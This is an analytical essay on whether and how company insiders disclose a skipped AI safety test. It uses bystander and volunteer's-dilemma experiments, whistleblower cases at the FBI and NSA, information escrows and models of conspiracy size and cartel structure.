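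| Group size | Each person volunteers: theory | Each person volunteers: fitted to data | At least one volunteers: theory | At least one volunteers: implied by data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 94% | 89% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 79% | 91% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 78% | 93% |

Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but the drop was too small to make larger groups fail more often. Goeree and colleagues attribute this departure from the theory mainly to random error. If people sometimes pick the worse option, their choices move towards 50–50. In a group of 12, where the theory predicts that each person will volunteer only 12 per cent of the time, that shift produces many extra volunteers.

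This explanation gives little reason to expect the same result in a company. A student can easily volunteer by mistake when it costs a few coins, but few people accuse their employer by mistake. Accidental leaks happen, but they don't depend on anyone misjudging whether reporting is worthwhile. The researchers also found large differences between individuals, and these seem more likely to appear in companies too.

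In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) ran a game closer to reporting wrongdoing. One player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others. Any victim could then pay 25 units to recover everybody's money, so c/b was 0.5, as in the first table above. The theory predicts that the chance of at least one victim acting falls from 75 per cent with two victims to 58 per cent with five.

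Among the 252 students who took part in Zurich, the share of victims who acted fell from 47 per cent in pairs to 24 per cent in groups of five. But the chance that at least one victim acted did not fall significantly, because larger groups had more victims who could act. If victims chose independently, these rates would give a 72 per cent chance that at least one acted in a pair and a 75 per cent chance in a group of five.

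In other groups, acting cost one victim 25 units and the rest 35. This small difference largely settled who would act. The victim with the lower cost acted 88 per cent of the time in pairs and 73 per cent in groups of five. The gap narrowed in the last five of 15 rounds, to 90 and 84 per cent, as players learned the game. Victims with the higher cost almost never acted. At both group sizes, someone recovered the money more often than when costs were equal.

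Przepiorka and Diekmann cite an earlier field experiment with a similar result, in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Trained nurses were equally likely to help whether or not another person was present, but students were less likely to help when someone else was there.

People who know about the missing test may feel excused from reporting it if someone else seems the obvious person to do so, such as a colleague who has already accepted another job or a safety officer whose role includes raising such problems. This works if that person reports it, but if the safety officer approved the shortcut, colleagues who assume she will report it may stay silent for a long time.

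Most of these groups are much smaller than the 30 or 300 people who might know about a shortcut. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2019) had people play the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. A higher cost of volunteering reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and individual volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. According to Campos-Mercade, people in this experiment and another, which between them tested groups of up to 300, stopped responding to size once a group was very large. Perhaps people feel little difference between being one of 100 and one of 300. If p does stop falling at some point, each additional insider beyond that point makes a report more likely, much as in the independent formula.

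### How many would speak if they were alone

The equilibrium formula assumes that everyone would report if they were the only insider, but some people never would, because they care little about the shortcut or would lose too much by reporting it. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) adds such people to the game. A lone insider reports only if willing. A group is more likely to contain a willing person, but each willing person may leave the reporting to someone else. The share of willing people determines which effect is larger.

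He tested this with 378 people in Hamburg. Each decision-maker had €10 and could pay €3 so that a recipient with nothing would get €5. One payment was enough, however many people could make it. He first recorded who paid when alone, then put those people into pools of six and told them how many of the six had paid.

When willing people were again the only decision-maker, about 85 per cent paid, whatever the pool. In groups drawn from a mostly willing pool, 52 per cent of willing people paid in pairs and 40 per cent in threes. In groups drawn from a mostly unwilling pool, 69 per cent paid in pairs and 60 per cent in threes. Willing people in groups were therefore more likely to pay when they had less reason to trust the others to do so.

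In another set of choices, people said what they would do for each possible number of willing people in the pool. When all six were willing, the recipient was 18 percentage points more likely to get the money from one person than from a pair, and 9 points more likely than from a group of three. When only one in six was willing, the recipient was 19 points less likely to get it from one person than from a pair, and 29 points less likely than from a group of three. The advantage shifted from groups to single people when about five in six were willing.

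Campos-Mercade also re-analysed 80 earlier studies of bystanders. A person in need was more likely to get help from a lone bystander in 32 of them and from a group in the other 48. Lone bystanders tended to do better than groups when the chance that a single person would help was above about 80 per cent. He warns that random variation would produce some of this pattern, because the same measurement of how often lone bystanders help appears on both sides of the comparison.

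Applying this result to whistleblowing, he concludes that a group of witnesses is more likely to report malpractice than one witness if few workers would be willing to face retaliation. That is plausible, but the tipping point is not always 80 per cent. In his model, it is 1 − (c/b)^(N/(N−1)), where b is the value that willing people place on a report. For a large group, it is close to 50 per cent if c/b is 0.5, but only 10 per cent if c/b is 0.9. When the cost of reporting is almost as high as its value to willing people, they have a strong reason to let someone else do it. A group can then do worse than one person, even if most people would stay silent alone.

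The experiment that most resembles whistleblowing may be an example of witnesses reporting less when others know too. In Choo, Grimm and colleagues' *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (2019), one player proposed how to divide a pot of money among several others. One or two of these were insiders who knew the size of the pot. The rest were outsiders who didn't know it but could reject an offer that looked unfair. An insider could pay to tell the outsiders the pot's true size.

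When the pot was small, a low offer was fair, and telling the outsiders this stopped them from rejecting it, so the insider gained too. When the pot was large, telling the truth helped only the outsiders. In both situations, about 60 per cent of insiders spoke up when no one else could. With a second insider present, those who stood to gain spoke up about as often, although they could have saved money by leaving it to the other. Among those whose only possible motive was altruism, the share fell to 20 per cent.

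If the two insiders decided independently, and each had a 20 per cent chance of disclosing, the outsiders would have a 36 per cent chance of learning the truth, well below the 60 per cent with one insider. With a personal gain at stake, each insider had a 60 per cent chance of disclosing, so the outsiders' chance would be 84 per cent. Adding an insider therefore made disclosure less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

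An earlier version, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016), concluded that policy should make sure potential whistleblowers see a gain for their own group, and need not worry about insiders leaving the reporting to each other. A comparison of one insider with two can't support a conclusion that broad. Whether it holds also depends on what insiders in a laboratory would gain. Someone who signed a false safety report and fears prosecution has a selfish reason to come forward, but an engineer who worries only about harm to strangers is closer to the altruistic case, in which each insider is less likely to report when there are more of them.

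### People who report whatever others do

The main objection to the volunteer's dilemma argument is that some people would report the missing test out of duty, whether or not they expected a colleague to report it. If 2 per cent of staff are like this, the chance that at least one of N insiders is such a person is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 6 per cent for 3 insiders, 45 per cent for 30 and 87 per cent for 100.

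These unconditional reporters differ from conditional reporters, who would report only if they thought nobody else would. With 3 or 30 insiders, the result is the same whether 2 per cent are unconditional or conditional reporters, because willing colleagues are too scarce to rely on. In larger groups, conditional reporters start to wait for each other. The table compares the possibilities, using c/b = 0.5 for everyone who weighs the costs.

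| Chance of at least one report | 3 insiders | 30 insiders | 100 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hopes another will report | 65% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% would report but hope another will; the rest never would | 6% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% report whatever others do; the rest never would | 6% | 45% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 2% report whatever others do; the rest hope another will | 65% | 51% | 87% | 99.8% |

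In the last row, the chance of a report falls as the group grows to about 35 insiders, then rises with each additional insider. In small groups, people who weigh the downsides of reporting do it less often because a few others will report unconditionally, so the overall chance is the same as if everyone were waiting for someone else to report. Beyond about 35 insiders, unconditional reporters are likely enough to be present that everyone else leaves the reporting to them, and each additional insider may be another unconditional reporter.

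The disagreement about large groups therefore depends heavily on whether a small minority of people would report regardless. Laboratory evidence on this is mixed. Campos-Mercade cites an experiment by Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo in which between 15 and 36 per cent of people helped because they wanted to be the helper. In his own experiment, every bystander waited for others in at least one round, although most would eventually have helped if nobody else had.

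The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the share of such people among those who know about a safety shortcut. The calculation also assumes that they are spread evenly among insiders. If managers avoid telling them, or if such people tend to leave companies that take shortcuts, 300 insiders might include none.

### Small stakes and careers

Helping cost one Danish krone (about 14 euro cents) in the Copenhagen experiment and €3 in the Hamburg one. The students in Zurich earned an average of 38 Swiss francs for an hour of play. Participants in all three experiments chose anonymously, among strangers who could not fire them or refuse to work with them again.

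The equilibrium depends only on the ratio c/b, so higher stakes matter only if they change that ratio. They can do so because an insider's cost can grow much faster than the benefit. Losing a career may be a million times worse than losing a krone, but few people would value a stranger's safety a million times as highly as the points that the Copenhagen victims lost. Far fewer people would then be willing to report even if they were alone. By Campos-Mercade's reasoning, this makes a larger group more useful, since it is more likely to contain one of them. But the cost to those few would be close to the benefit, so they would have more reason to wait for each other.

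The finding most likely to apply to a company is that each person acts less when others could act, because it appears both in games for money and in staged emergencies. The size of this drop is uncertain, and so is the effect on the whole group. In the laboratory, larger groups usually did at least as well as smaller ones, and Campos-Mercade cites a study of surveillance footage from several countries in which people in public conflicts were more likely to get help when more bystanders were present. But stopping a street fight takes minutes and rarely leads to anyone losing a job. The whistleblowing experiment, which found the opposite when insiders had nothing to gain, had at most two insiders and also used small sums.

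In these reporting and rescue games, the first person to make a sacrifice was certain to get the result. An insider who reports the missing test, however, may lose their job and still not be believed. If a lone report succeeds only half the time, reporting alone is worth the risk only when b is more than twice c.

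## When one report is not enough: corroboration, anonymity and joint action

An insider who reports the missing test may have no document to prove that it was never done. Her managers may persuade others that she is mistaken or bitter, or the office that receives her report may do nothing. Outsiders may then believe her only if a second insider confirms her account. This requirement reduces the chance of disclosure far more in small groups than in large ones. It also changes the reasoning in the volunteer's dilemma, because a colleague's report can now make an insider's own report more useful instead of unnecessary.

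### Frederic Whitehurst and the FBI laboratory

Whitehurst, the whistleblower in Grimes's FBI case, was a chemist who joined the laboratory in 1986. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Background to the OIG Investigation* describes what happened to his complaints. He says he soon told managers that Terry Rudolph, the examiner who trained him, was careless about contamination, and that they did nothing. In May 1989, during a trial, he told a defence expert that the explosive traces Rudolph had found might have come from contamination. Two months later the trial's prosecutor wrote to the laboratory's director that Rudolph's analysis was deficient.

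The laboratory therefore had complaints about one examiner from two independent people. One manager found that notes were missing from Rudolph's files, but another reviewed 95 cases and reported no technical errors, and the laboratory took no further action. In October 1990 the FBI suspended Whitehurst for a week without pay for approaching the defence expert. He complained again that December, and a new review found that 57 of 200 cases lacked enough information to support some of Rudolph's conclusions. The director gave Rudolph an oral warning and a cash bonus at the same meeting.

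Auditors from the inspector general's office, which is outside the FBI, heard Whitehurst's complaints in late 1993. The office at first left most of the complaints to other inquiries. In January 1995 Whitehurst's unit chief told the office that another examiner's reports had significantly changed some of Whitehurst's findings. In May a fellow explosives examiner, Steven Burmeister, supported Whitehurst's claim that unqualified colleagues had wrongly identified an explosive in the World Trade Center bombing case. Burmeister only partly corroborated Whitehurst's account, because he had noticed no significant changes to his own findings. The inspector general still widened the investigation because of Burmeister's interview and further letters from Whitehurst.

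Whitehurst's allegations reached national television that September. The inspector general found significant problems at the laboratory in 1997, and the FBI decided to bring in outside reviewers (*FBI Settles With Ex-Crime Lab Supervisor*, Los Angeles Times). Whitehurst spent about a year on paid suspension, then resigned in February 1998 with a settlement worth more than $1.16 million (*FBI Whistleblower Settles*, Government Executive, 1998).

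This history complicates Grimes's account, in which superiors ignored the letters and exposure came in 1998. The public heard the allegations three years earlier, and the laboratory had investigated several of them. Those reviews may have made Whitehurst harder to believe, because the FBI could respond to the television interviews by announcing that it had checked more than 250 cases and found no tampering. Whistleblower Network News' *Dr. Whitehurst and the FBI Lab Scandal* reports that he later discovered the Justice Department had not kept its promise to review the cases that bad forensic work might have affected.

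### The NSA staff who spoke before Snowden

Three senior National Security Agency employees, Thomas Drake, William Binney and Kirk Wiebe, spent years telling people that the agency was collecting huge amounts of Americans' communications data, according to *Three Former NSA Employees Praise Edward Snowden, Corroborate Key Claims* (Government Executive, 2013). Wiebe and some colleagues complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, but he later said at a public event that this "resulted in absolutely nothing" (Government Executive, 2013).

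The Department of Defense inspector general did audit two NSA data systems after a hotline complaint, which may well have been the one Wiebe meant. But the allegations listed in the audit report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), concern fraud, waste and abuse in developing the systems. The report was also top secret, and the government blacked out much of it before releasing it. A complaint can therefore lead to a full audit without the public learning anything about the practice that most worried the people who complained.

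Drake also took his concerns to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but eventually dropped those charges, according to Frontline's *Thomas Drake*. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2011 and received a year's probation and community service, as reported in Wolverton's *Guardian Posts Live Chat with Edward Snowden* (2013).

In June 2013 Edward Snowden exposed the PRISM programme with internal documents. Three earlier NSA whistleblowers said his documents proved what they had been claiming, according to The Brad Blog's *3 Bush-Era NSA Whistleblowers*. One person with documents achieved what three experienced officials without them could not, so the number of reporters needed depends greatly on what each can prove. The earlier reports were still useful, because once the documents were public, people who had helped design the agency's systems could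 confirm some of what Snowden said.

### If two reports are needed

Suppose outsiders will believe that the test is missing only if two insiders independently report it within the same year. The chance that nobody reports is still (1 − p)^N. The chance that exactly one person does is Np(1 − p)^(N−1), because any of the N insiders could be that person. The chance of at least two reports is the remainder:

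1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

| Chance of exposure within a year | 3 insiders | 30 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report is enough, p = 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Two are needed, p = 1% | 0.03% | 3.6% | 80% |
| Two are needed, p = 10% in one company in ten, 0 in the rest | 0.3% | 8% | 10% |

When these chances are small, the chance of two reports is roughly p² multiplied by the number of pairs of insiders. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 people form 3 pairs, 30 form 435 and 300 form 44,850. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, so doubling the group makes exposure about four times as likely. Going from 3 insiders to 30 multiplies the chance of at least one report by about 9 and the chance of at least two by about 120.

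The last row of the table uses the earlier example in which willing reporters are concentrated in a few companies. When two reports are needed, this concentration makes exposure more likely in small groups, because an insider who reports probably works in a company where others would too. With 300 insiders, it makes exposure much less likely, as it did when one report was enough.

The office that receives reports can raise the chance of corroboration by keeping unconfirmed reports from earlier years. With 30 insiders and p = 1 per cent, the chance that at least two people report over ten years is about 80 per cent. If the office discards unconfirmed reports at the end of each year, two must arrive in the same year, and the chance falls to about 31 per cent.

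### One suspect in three, or one in three hundred

Fear of retaliation should also depend on how many people know. If a company learns that someone has reported the missing test, suspects every insider equally and blames one, each of 3 insiders has a 33 per cent chance of being blamed. The chance falls to 3.3 per cent with 30 insiders and 0.3 per cent with 300. The individual disclosure rate, p, may therefore rise as the group grows, counteracting diffusion of responsibility. Most of the protection comes from the first few dozen people, so p might rise considerably between 3 and 30 insiders but hardly at all between 30 and 300.

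If p rose in proportion to N, the chance of one disclosure would grow with the square of N while that chance was small, and the chance of two would grow with the fourth power. No known data show a rise that steep, but even a modest rise would make a secret shared by three people much less likely to get out than the basic formula implies.

In practice, suspicion rarely falls equally on all insiders. A report that quotes a message sent to two people makes both of them suspects, even if 300 people know about the missing test. An engineer who objected at a meeting will be suspected before a colleague who said nothing. A company may also decide that it can punish all 3 insiders, which it could hardly do with 300.

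Anonymity also depends on the person who receives the report. The lawyer for the three NSA employees claimed that the inspector general had given their names to prosecutors, according to The Brad Blog. Many people who spoke to the auditors in 2004 asked not to be named because they feared reprisal by management. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General explained that the auditors often combined several people's information in one paragraph to strengthen their conclusions. This may also have made individual sources harder to identify. But outsiders can't easily check whether an unnamed person was in a position to know, so they may want more confirmation before they believe the report.

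### Why an investigator should be hard to predict

Keeping a name secret does not help much if the investigator's actions reveal it. Suppose only one engineer knows about the missing test, and a regulator visits the laboratory only after receiving a report. If the regulator arrives, the manager knows that the engineer reported it.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between someone who may misbehave, a monitor who sees it, and a principal who must decide whether to intervene. The principal cannot verify the monitor's message, and the accused can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. The more closely the principal's actions follow the messages, the more they reveal what the monitor said, and the easier it is to target threats at monitors who report. A principal who responds too readily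 to reports may therefore stop receiving them.

In the laboratory, the manager could tell the engineer that he will dismiss her if the regulator ever comes. If the regulator acts only on reports and the threat works, the engineer doesn't report, the regulator doesn't visit, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. Suppose the regulator also visits a quarter of the laboratories that nobody has reported. The manager must then either abandon the threat or sometimes dismiss an engineer who stayed silent, and lose her skills. The engineer also gains less from staying silent, because silence no longer guarantees her job.

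The extra visits also hide who reported. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer has reported. If the regulator acts only on reports, a visit makes him certain. If it acts on every report but also visits a quarter of the laboratories nobody has reported, a visit raises his estimate only to about 31 per cent. If it also ignored a quarter of reports at random, his estimate would rise only to 25 per cent. That seems unwise for a dangerous model, because one of the ignored reports might be an urgent warning. More unprompted inspections would cost money, but they give most of the same protection. They matter most when very few people know, because an insider in a group of 300 can already hide among the others.

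Counting accusers creates a different problem. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, modelled a potential abuser who faces a severe punishment if convicted. Abusing one person gives him more reason to spare the next, so a true victim should expect that others have nothing to report. Each person's willingness to report also depends on whether they expect others to report. Together these effects can make reports almost worthless as evidence and leave abuse common. One remedy in the model is a lighter punishment. The problem is less serious when all the insiders know about one missing test than when a manager weakens several tests and lets a different engineer see each.

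### Waiting for others to go first

If one report is enough to expose the shortcut, and exposing it matters more to insiders than the consequences of reporting, universal silence is unstable because any insider could do better by speaking. But universal silence is stable if two reports are needed. An engineer who expects nobody to back her would lose her job and achieve nothing by reporting, and each of her colleagues can reason the same way, even though all of them might gladly speak together.

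The same difficulty can arise when an investigator looks for support among colleagues. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service. In its model, investigating every report isn't worthwhile, so the investigator treats wide support as a sign that a report is genuine. Support doesn't matter for catastrophic violations, which outsiders can verify, or for trivial ones, which the investigator dismisses. A missing test of an AI model probably lies between these extremes until the AI harms someone.

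The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such a group can suddenly start to act. In his 1978 threshold model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have done so. Suppose that among 30 insiders, one would report the missing test alone, another would join after one report, another after two, and so on up to 29. The first report then sets off all the rest. But if the person who needed one report needs two instead, only the first person speaks, so this small change in one person's threshold cuts the number of reports from 30 to 1.

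Larger groups are more likely to contain someone willing to speak first, but whether the others follow depends on whether they are waiting for a fixed number of people to speak or a fixed share of the group. An engineer who wants two colleagues to speak up with her will find them more easily among 300 people than among 30. If she instead waits until a tenth of the insiders have spoken, she needs 3 people in the smaller group and 30 in the larger.

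Insiders usually don't know each other's thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people often hide their real opinions when honesty could hurt them, so everyone underestimates how many others agree. He used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised even their participants. Similarly, three hundred staff could privately object to the missing test while each believes the rest accept it. One conversation or resignation might change that, so a group that has long been silent may still be close to speaking. Staff can avoid going first by signing a statement together, as some at AI companies have done, but somebody must still risk asking the first colleague to sign.

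### Information escrows

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to report misconduct without being the first to come forward. An insider gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, the escrow agent, who keeps it confidential until a set number of matching complaints arrive and then sends them all to the authorities. The proposal mainly concerns sexual harassment, but Ayres and Unkovic also apply it to whistleblowing in companies and government.

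A depositor knows that she won't face the accused alone. Because she doesn't know whether anyone has deposited before her, the complaints are also more convincing as evidence. If an engineer and a release manager separately describe the same cancelled test, neither can have copied the other unless they colluded. The three NSA officials knew one another, so they could not offer that assurance.

If outsiders would have believed a single report, an escrow has a disadvantage, because it holds back complaints that are never matched. It must attract enough extra complaints to make up for these. If each insider would report directly with a p of 1 per cent, an escrow that needs two complaints leads to disclosure equally often only if each insider's yearly chance of depositing a complaint is about 10 per cent with 3 insiders, 3.3 per cent with 30 and 1.6 per cent with 300. Escrows therefore suit widely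 shared secrets much better than closely held ones. If a single report would have persuaded nobody, however, any increase in willingness to report is a gain. Ayres and Unkovic similarly expect escrows to help most when people report too little and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing.

Allegation escrows were proposed before any existed. Callisto, a US non-profit organisation, later built a matching system for survivors of sexual assault, at first for university students. Such a service can count its matches, but comparing its users with other survivors cannot easily show that it makes people more willing to report, because those who seek it out may already be more willing. Callisto's experience may also be a poor guide to what would happen in laboratories. Survivors of the same attacker usually report separate attacks, whereas insiders would report the same missing test.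 This would make their reports easier to match, but they would all have the same employer to fear.

The most serious objection for safety is delay. If each of 30 insiders has a 3.3 per cent chance of making a deposit in a given year, the first complaint would wait about a year on average for a second, and a dangerous model might be in public use throughout. Ayres and Unkovic reply that escrows can sometimes speed up disclosure, because many people would otherwise have said nothing. They would also let depositors complain directly at any time. That helps if a depositor realises that the danger is urgent, but it does not protect the public if she assumes that making the deposit was enough. Most existing escrows of other kinds give the agent little discretion over when to release information, and an agent bound in that way would have to withhold an urgent warning until another insider came forward.

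## How large a group that hides something can afford to be

In the calculations so far, the number of insiders was fixed. But the people who start a secret shortcut usually have some say in how many others they involve. If they expect insiders to talk, they can involve fewer people or leave the safety step in place. Each extra member adds skill and labour but could also disclose the secret.

In 1906, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that members of a secret society have to trust each other to stay silent but have little evidence on which to base that trust, because a member can betray the secret in a careless moment or a passing mood. He added that secrecy tempts people to disclose what they know, since they feel a secret's power most strongly when they reveal it. He therefore thought that secrecy could protect a group only for a time.

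However, he thought that belonging to a group strengthens each member against the temptation to tell, whereas unconnected individuals would soon let a secret out. He therefore did not expect leaks simply to multiply with members. This is another reason to doubt that insiders act independently. He also observed that secrets are harder to keep in a small community, where people see a lot of each other, than in a large one. Everyone in a laboratory of 20 people would notice a testing team with nothing to do, but few people in a company of 5,000 would. A shortcut can therefore be easier to hide in a large company, even if having many insiders makes it harder.

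### A simple model of group size

Suppose a group of N people gains B × ln N a year from a shortcut, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of the group adds the same amount, about 0.69 × B, so each extra person adds less than the last. One person alone gains nothing, since ln 1 is zero, so the model describes shortcuts that need cooperation.

Exposure costs the group L. If one disclosure is enough for exposure, and p × N is small, the chance of exposure within the year is roughly p × N. The group's net gain is then

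B ln N − L p N

One more member adds about B/N to the gain and Lp to the expected loss. The two are equal when

N = B/(L p)

which is the best size for the group.

If B is 1, L is 20 and p is 1 per cent, the best size is 5. If p is 3 per cent, the formula gives 1.7, but the net gain is negative for any number of people, so nobody takes the shortcut. With these values of B and L, this happens whenever p is above about 1.8 per cent.

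| Individual disclosure rate (p) | Best size | Net gain | Chance of a disclosure within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.9 | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 1.3 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.6 | 4.9% |
| 3% | None | None | No shortcut to disclose |

The chance of a disclosure is the same in the first three rows because p × N equals B/L, or 5 per cent, at the best size. When insiders are more likely to talk, the group shrinks enough to cancel the extra risk. Every additional insider makes disclosure more likely within each company, but someone who compared these companies from outside would find that secrets shared by 50 people came out as often as secrets shared by 5. Comparing companies can therefore hide the effect of N, unless something other than the group's own caution determines how many people know.

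The values of B and L are only illustrative, and the choice of ln N affects the result. If one person could gain by acting alone, a p of 3 per cent might reduce the group to one person instead of preventing the shortcut. The model also keeps p constant, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma p falls slightly faster than N grows. Adding people would then not increase the risk, and the model would give no upper limit on the group's size.

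Whether insiders deter a shortcut also depends heavily on whether outsiders would believe just one of them. If outsiders believe the secret only after two insiders report it in the same year, the best group size at p = 1 per cent rises from 5 to about 25. To make every group size unprofitable, p would have to be about 19 per cent, ten times as high as when one report is enough.

### Why good protection can reduce the number of disclosures

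Suppose 100 companies are considering a shortcut like this one. If p is 1 per cent, all of them take it with 5 insiders each, and about 5 of the secrets come out in the first year. If legal protection for insiders raises p to 3 per cent, and the companies know this, none of them takes the shortcut and no insider has anything to disclose. Someone who judged the law by the number of disclosures would see a fall from 5 to 0 and might think it had failed.

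If p were zero, there would also be no disclosures, but all 100 companies would be taking the shortcut. A low number of disclosures can therefore mean either that insiders are very likely to speak or that they never do.

A surge in disclosures followed by a decline is better evidence of deterrence than a low number from the start. If protection improves after the 100 companies have already started, p rises to 3 per cent in each group of 5, and about 14 secrets come out in the next year instead of 5. The number then falls as companies abandon the shortcut and no new groups form. Random inspections provide even better evidence, because they can find shortcuts that nobody has reported.

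Deterrence also depends on how likely managers think disclosure is. A manager who thinks p is 0.5 per cent when it is really 3 per cent will involve 10 people, and the chance of a disclosure within a year will be 26 per cent instead of the 5 per cent he expected. Many disclosures may come from companies whose managers underestimated p in this way.

### The minimum crew

Some shortcuts need more people than the best size, so the group must accept more risk than it would choose. This is worthwhile only up to a point. In the example with p = 1 per cent, a shortcut that needs 7 people is still worth taking, though it benefits the group less than one that needs 5. A shortcut that needs 13 or more is not worth taking.

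An executive and the author of a safety report might be able to publish a false figure on their own. But if a laboratory has promised to monitor its model for misuse around the clock, and the department of 40 that does this quietly stops, all 40 are likely to know. The table compares these shortcuts, using the same B and L and assuming that insiders act independently.

| | 2 insiders | 40 insiders |
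|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disclosure within one year, p = 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Chance of a disclosure within five years, p = 1% | 10% | 87% |
| Value of p above which the shortcut doesn't pay | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the shortcut exists after five years of silence, if it was 50% at first | 47% | 12% |

A modest rise in p would therefore deter the department's shortcut well before it deterred the one that needs two people. Most of the remaining shortcuts would involve few people, and outsiders can infer the least from silence about these, so inspectors have a reason to concentrate on safety steps that one or two people could skip or misreport.

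The number of people needed to take a shortcut is only a lower limit on the number who know about it. One executive can cancel a safety test, but the testing team will know that it didn't run the test. AI agents could reduce the number of people needed by taking over part of the work.

### What dividing the secret does

A group that compartmentalises information could use many people's labour while few of them know enough to disclose the secret. Simmel described a Czech secret order, the Omladina, whose leaders formed small groups. Ordinary members knew only the others in their own group, and most leaders did not know each other. One man, the "dictator", knew all the leaders. A court case still made the order public in 1893.

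Suppose that 30 people at the laboratory know about the missing test, but 15 know only that nobody ran it and the other 15 know only that the laboratory promised it. Outsiders learn the whole secret only if someone from each half comes forward. At p = 1 per cent, the chance that this happens within a year is 2 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if all 30 know the whole secret and one report is enough. A single conversation between members of the two halves could remove much of this difference.

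Keeping partial reports helps a regulator, as keeping unconfirmed ones does. A regulator that keeps partial reports has a 61 per cent chance of having both halves within ten years, compared with 18 per cent for one that discards them each year.

In *How to Organize Crime* (2008), the economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac studied who in a criminal group should hold information about whom. Criminals can't enforce agreements in court. In the model, if Ann gives Bob compromising information about herself, Bob can punish her for letting the group down, so she has more reason to cooperate. But if the authorities catch Bob, they also catch Ann.

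An earlier version, *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006), illustrates this with four people. The group gains 1 for each person who reveals their information to someone else and loses 2 for each person caught. Two members, A and B, each have a 25 per cent chance of being caught on their own and hold information about each other. The other two, C and D, each have a higher chance, β. If C confides in D, C is at risk whenever the authorities catch D, which has probability β. If C confides in A or B, C is at risk whenever they catch either A or B, which has probability 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The group does best with two separate pairs if β is below 7/16. Above that, C and D should both confide in A or B, which makes that pair the centre of the organisation.

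In the general model, Baccara and Bar-Isaac found that members who face similar risks should form pairs or share nothing. When the risks are very unequal, the best structure is a hierarchy around the one or two people the authorities are least likely to catch. The authorities can therefore change the structure by choosing whom to investigate. If equal scrutiny would lead the group to form pairs, they can do better by ignoring one member completely and watching the rest equally. The group then shares its information with the ignored member, and this hierarchy works less well than the pairs would have.

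In the model, the danger comes from outside, and nobody confesses out of conscience. After the authorities have caught somebody, the model may help an investigator guess who knows most, but it is little help in judging how likely an employee is to come forward. An employer also needs compromising information less, because it can use pay, promotion and dismissal to secure cooperation.

### Secret networks that investigators have mapped

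In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse, secretly fixed prices. In 1993, the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed the networks behind three of these conspiracies, and OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarises their findings. Turbines involved complicated decisions, which legal businesses usually handle best when they share authority widely. Switchgear and transformers involved simpler decisions, which suited a hierarchy.

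Baker and Faulkner found the reverse, with the turbine conspiracy the most centralised and those in switchgear and transformers decentralised. They concluded that secret networks are not organised for efficiency in the way legal ones are. Being central to a conspiracy raised the chance of a guilty verdict most, followed by taking part in a decentralised one. Top executives were also at greater risk in the turbine conspiracy.

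These results show who was convicted after the conspiracies were exposed. Because all three were exposed, the results cannot show whether centralised conspiracies are less likely to be exposed. With only three conspiracies, the differences between them could also have causes other than secrecy.

In 2007, the criminologist Carlo Morselli and his colleagues proposed a more general trade-off, in which close contact between members makes a group more efficient but exposes more of it when investigators find one person. They compared a terrorist network with a criminal enterprise and argued that criminals who need regular income put more weight on efficiency, while terrorists can wait longer between actions and put more weight on security. Manzi and Calderoni (2026) write in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* that later studies do not consistently support such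 a sharp division.

Manzi and Calderoni tested the trade-off by simulating a drug trafficking organisation over five years, using details from a police investigation in Naples. They compared efficient, secure and intermediate versions of the organisation and varied the number and timing of arrests. The efficient version did better when arrests were light, and the secure version was more likely to survive when they were heavy. This is partly because the researchers made the efficient version more visible to the police, but the result still suggests that a group's structure reflects the pressure it expects. If 300 people at a laboratory know about the missing test, its managers may have expected little trouble from those people.

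*How a cartel operates* (Ponce and Roldán, 2017) applies similar reasoning to makers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use to melt scrap. The companies fixed prices from about 1992 to 1998, raising them by around 45 per cent. In the paper's simplest example, three people have three tasks. The group does better when each person joins two tasks than when each works alone, because the members can coordinate. It also does better than when everyone joins all three, because investigating any member would then expose the whole group.

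Records from the European Commission showed relatively few links between the people who attended the real cartel's meetings. Ponce and Roldán suggest that its organisers limited contact for security, although busy executives might also have skipped meetings for ordinary reasons. The investigation began with a customer's complaint, so limiting contact between members did not protect the cartel from the people it overcharged. In the case of the missing test, no customer has a similar reason to complain until the model causes harm.

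### Cartels and the race to confess

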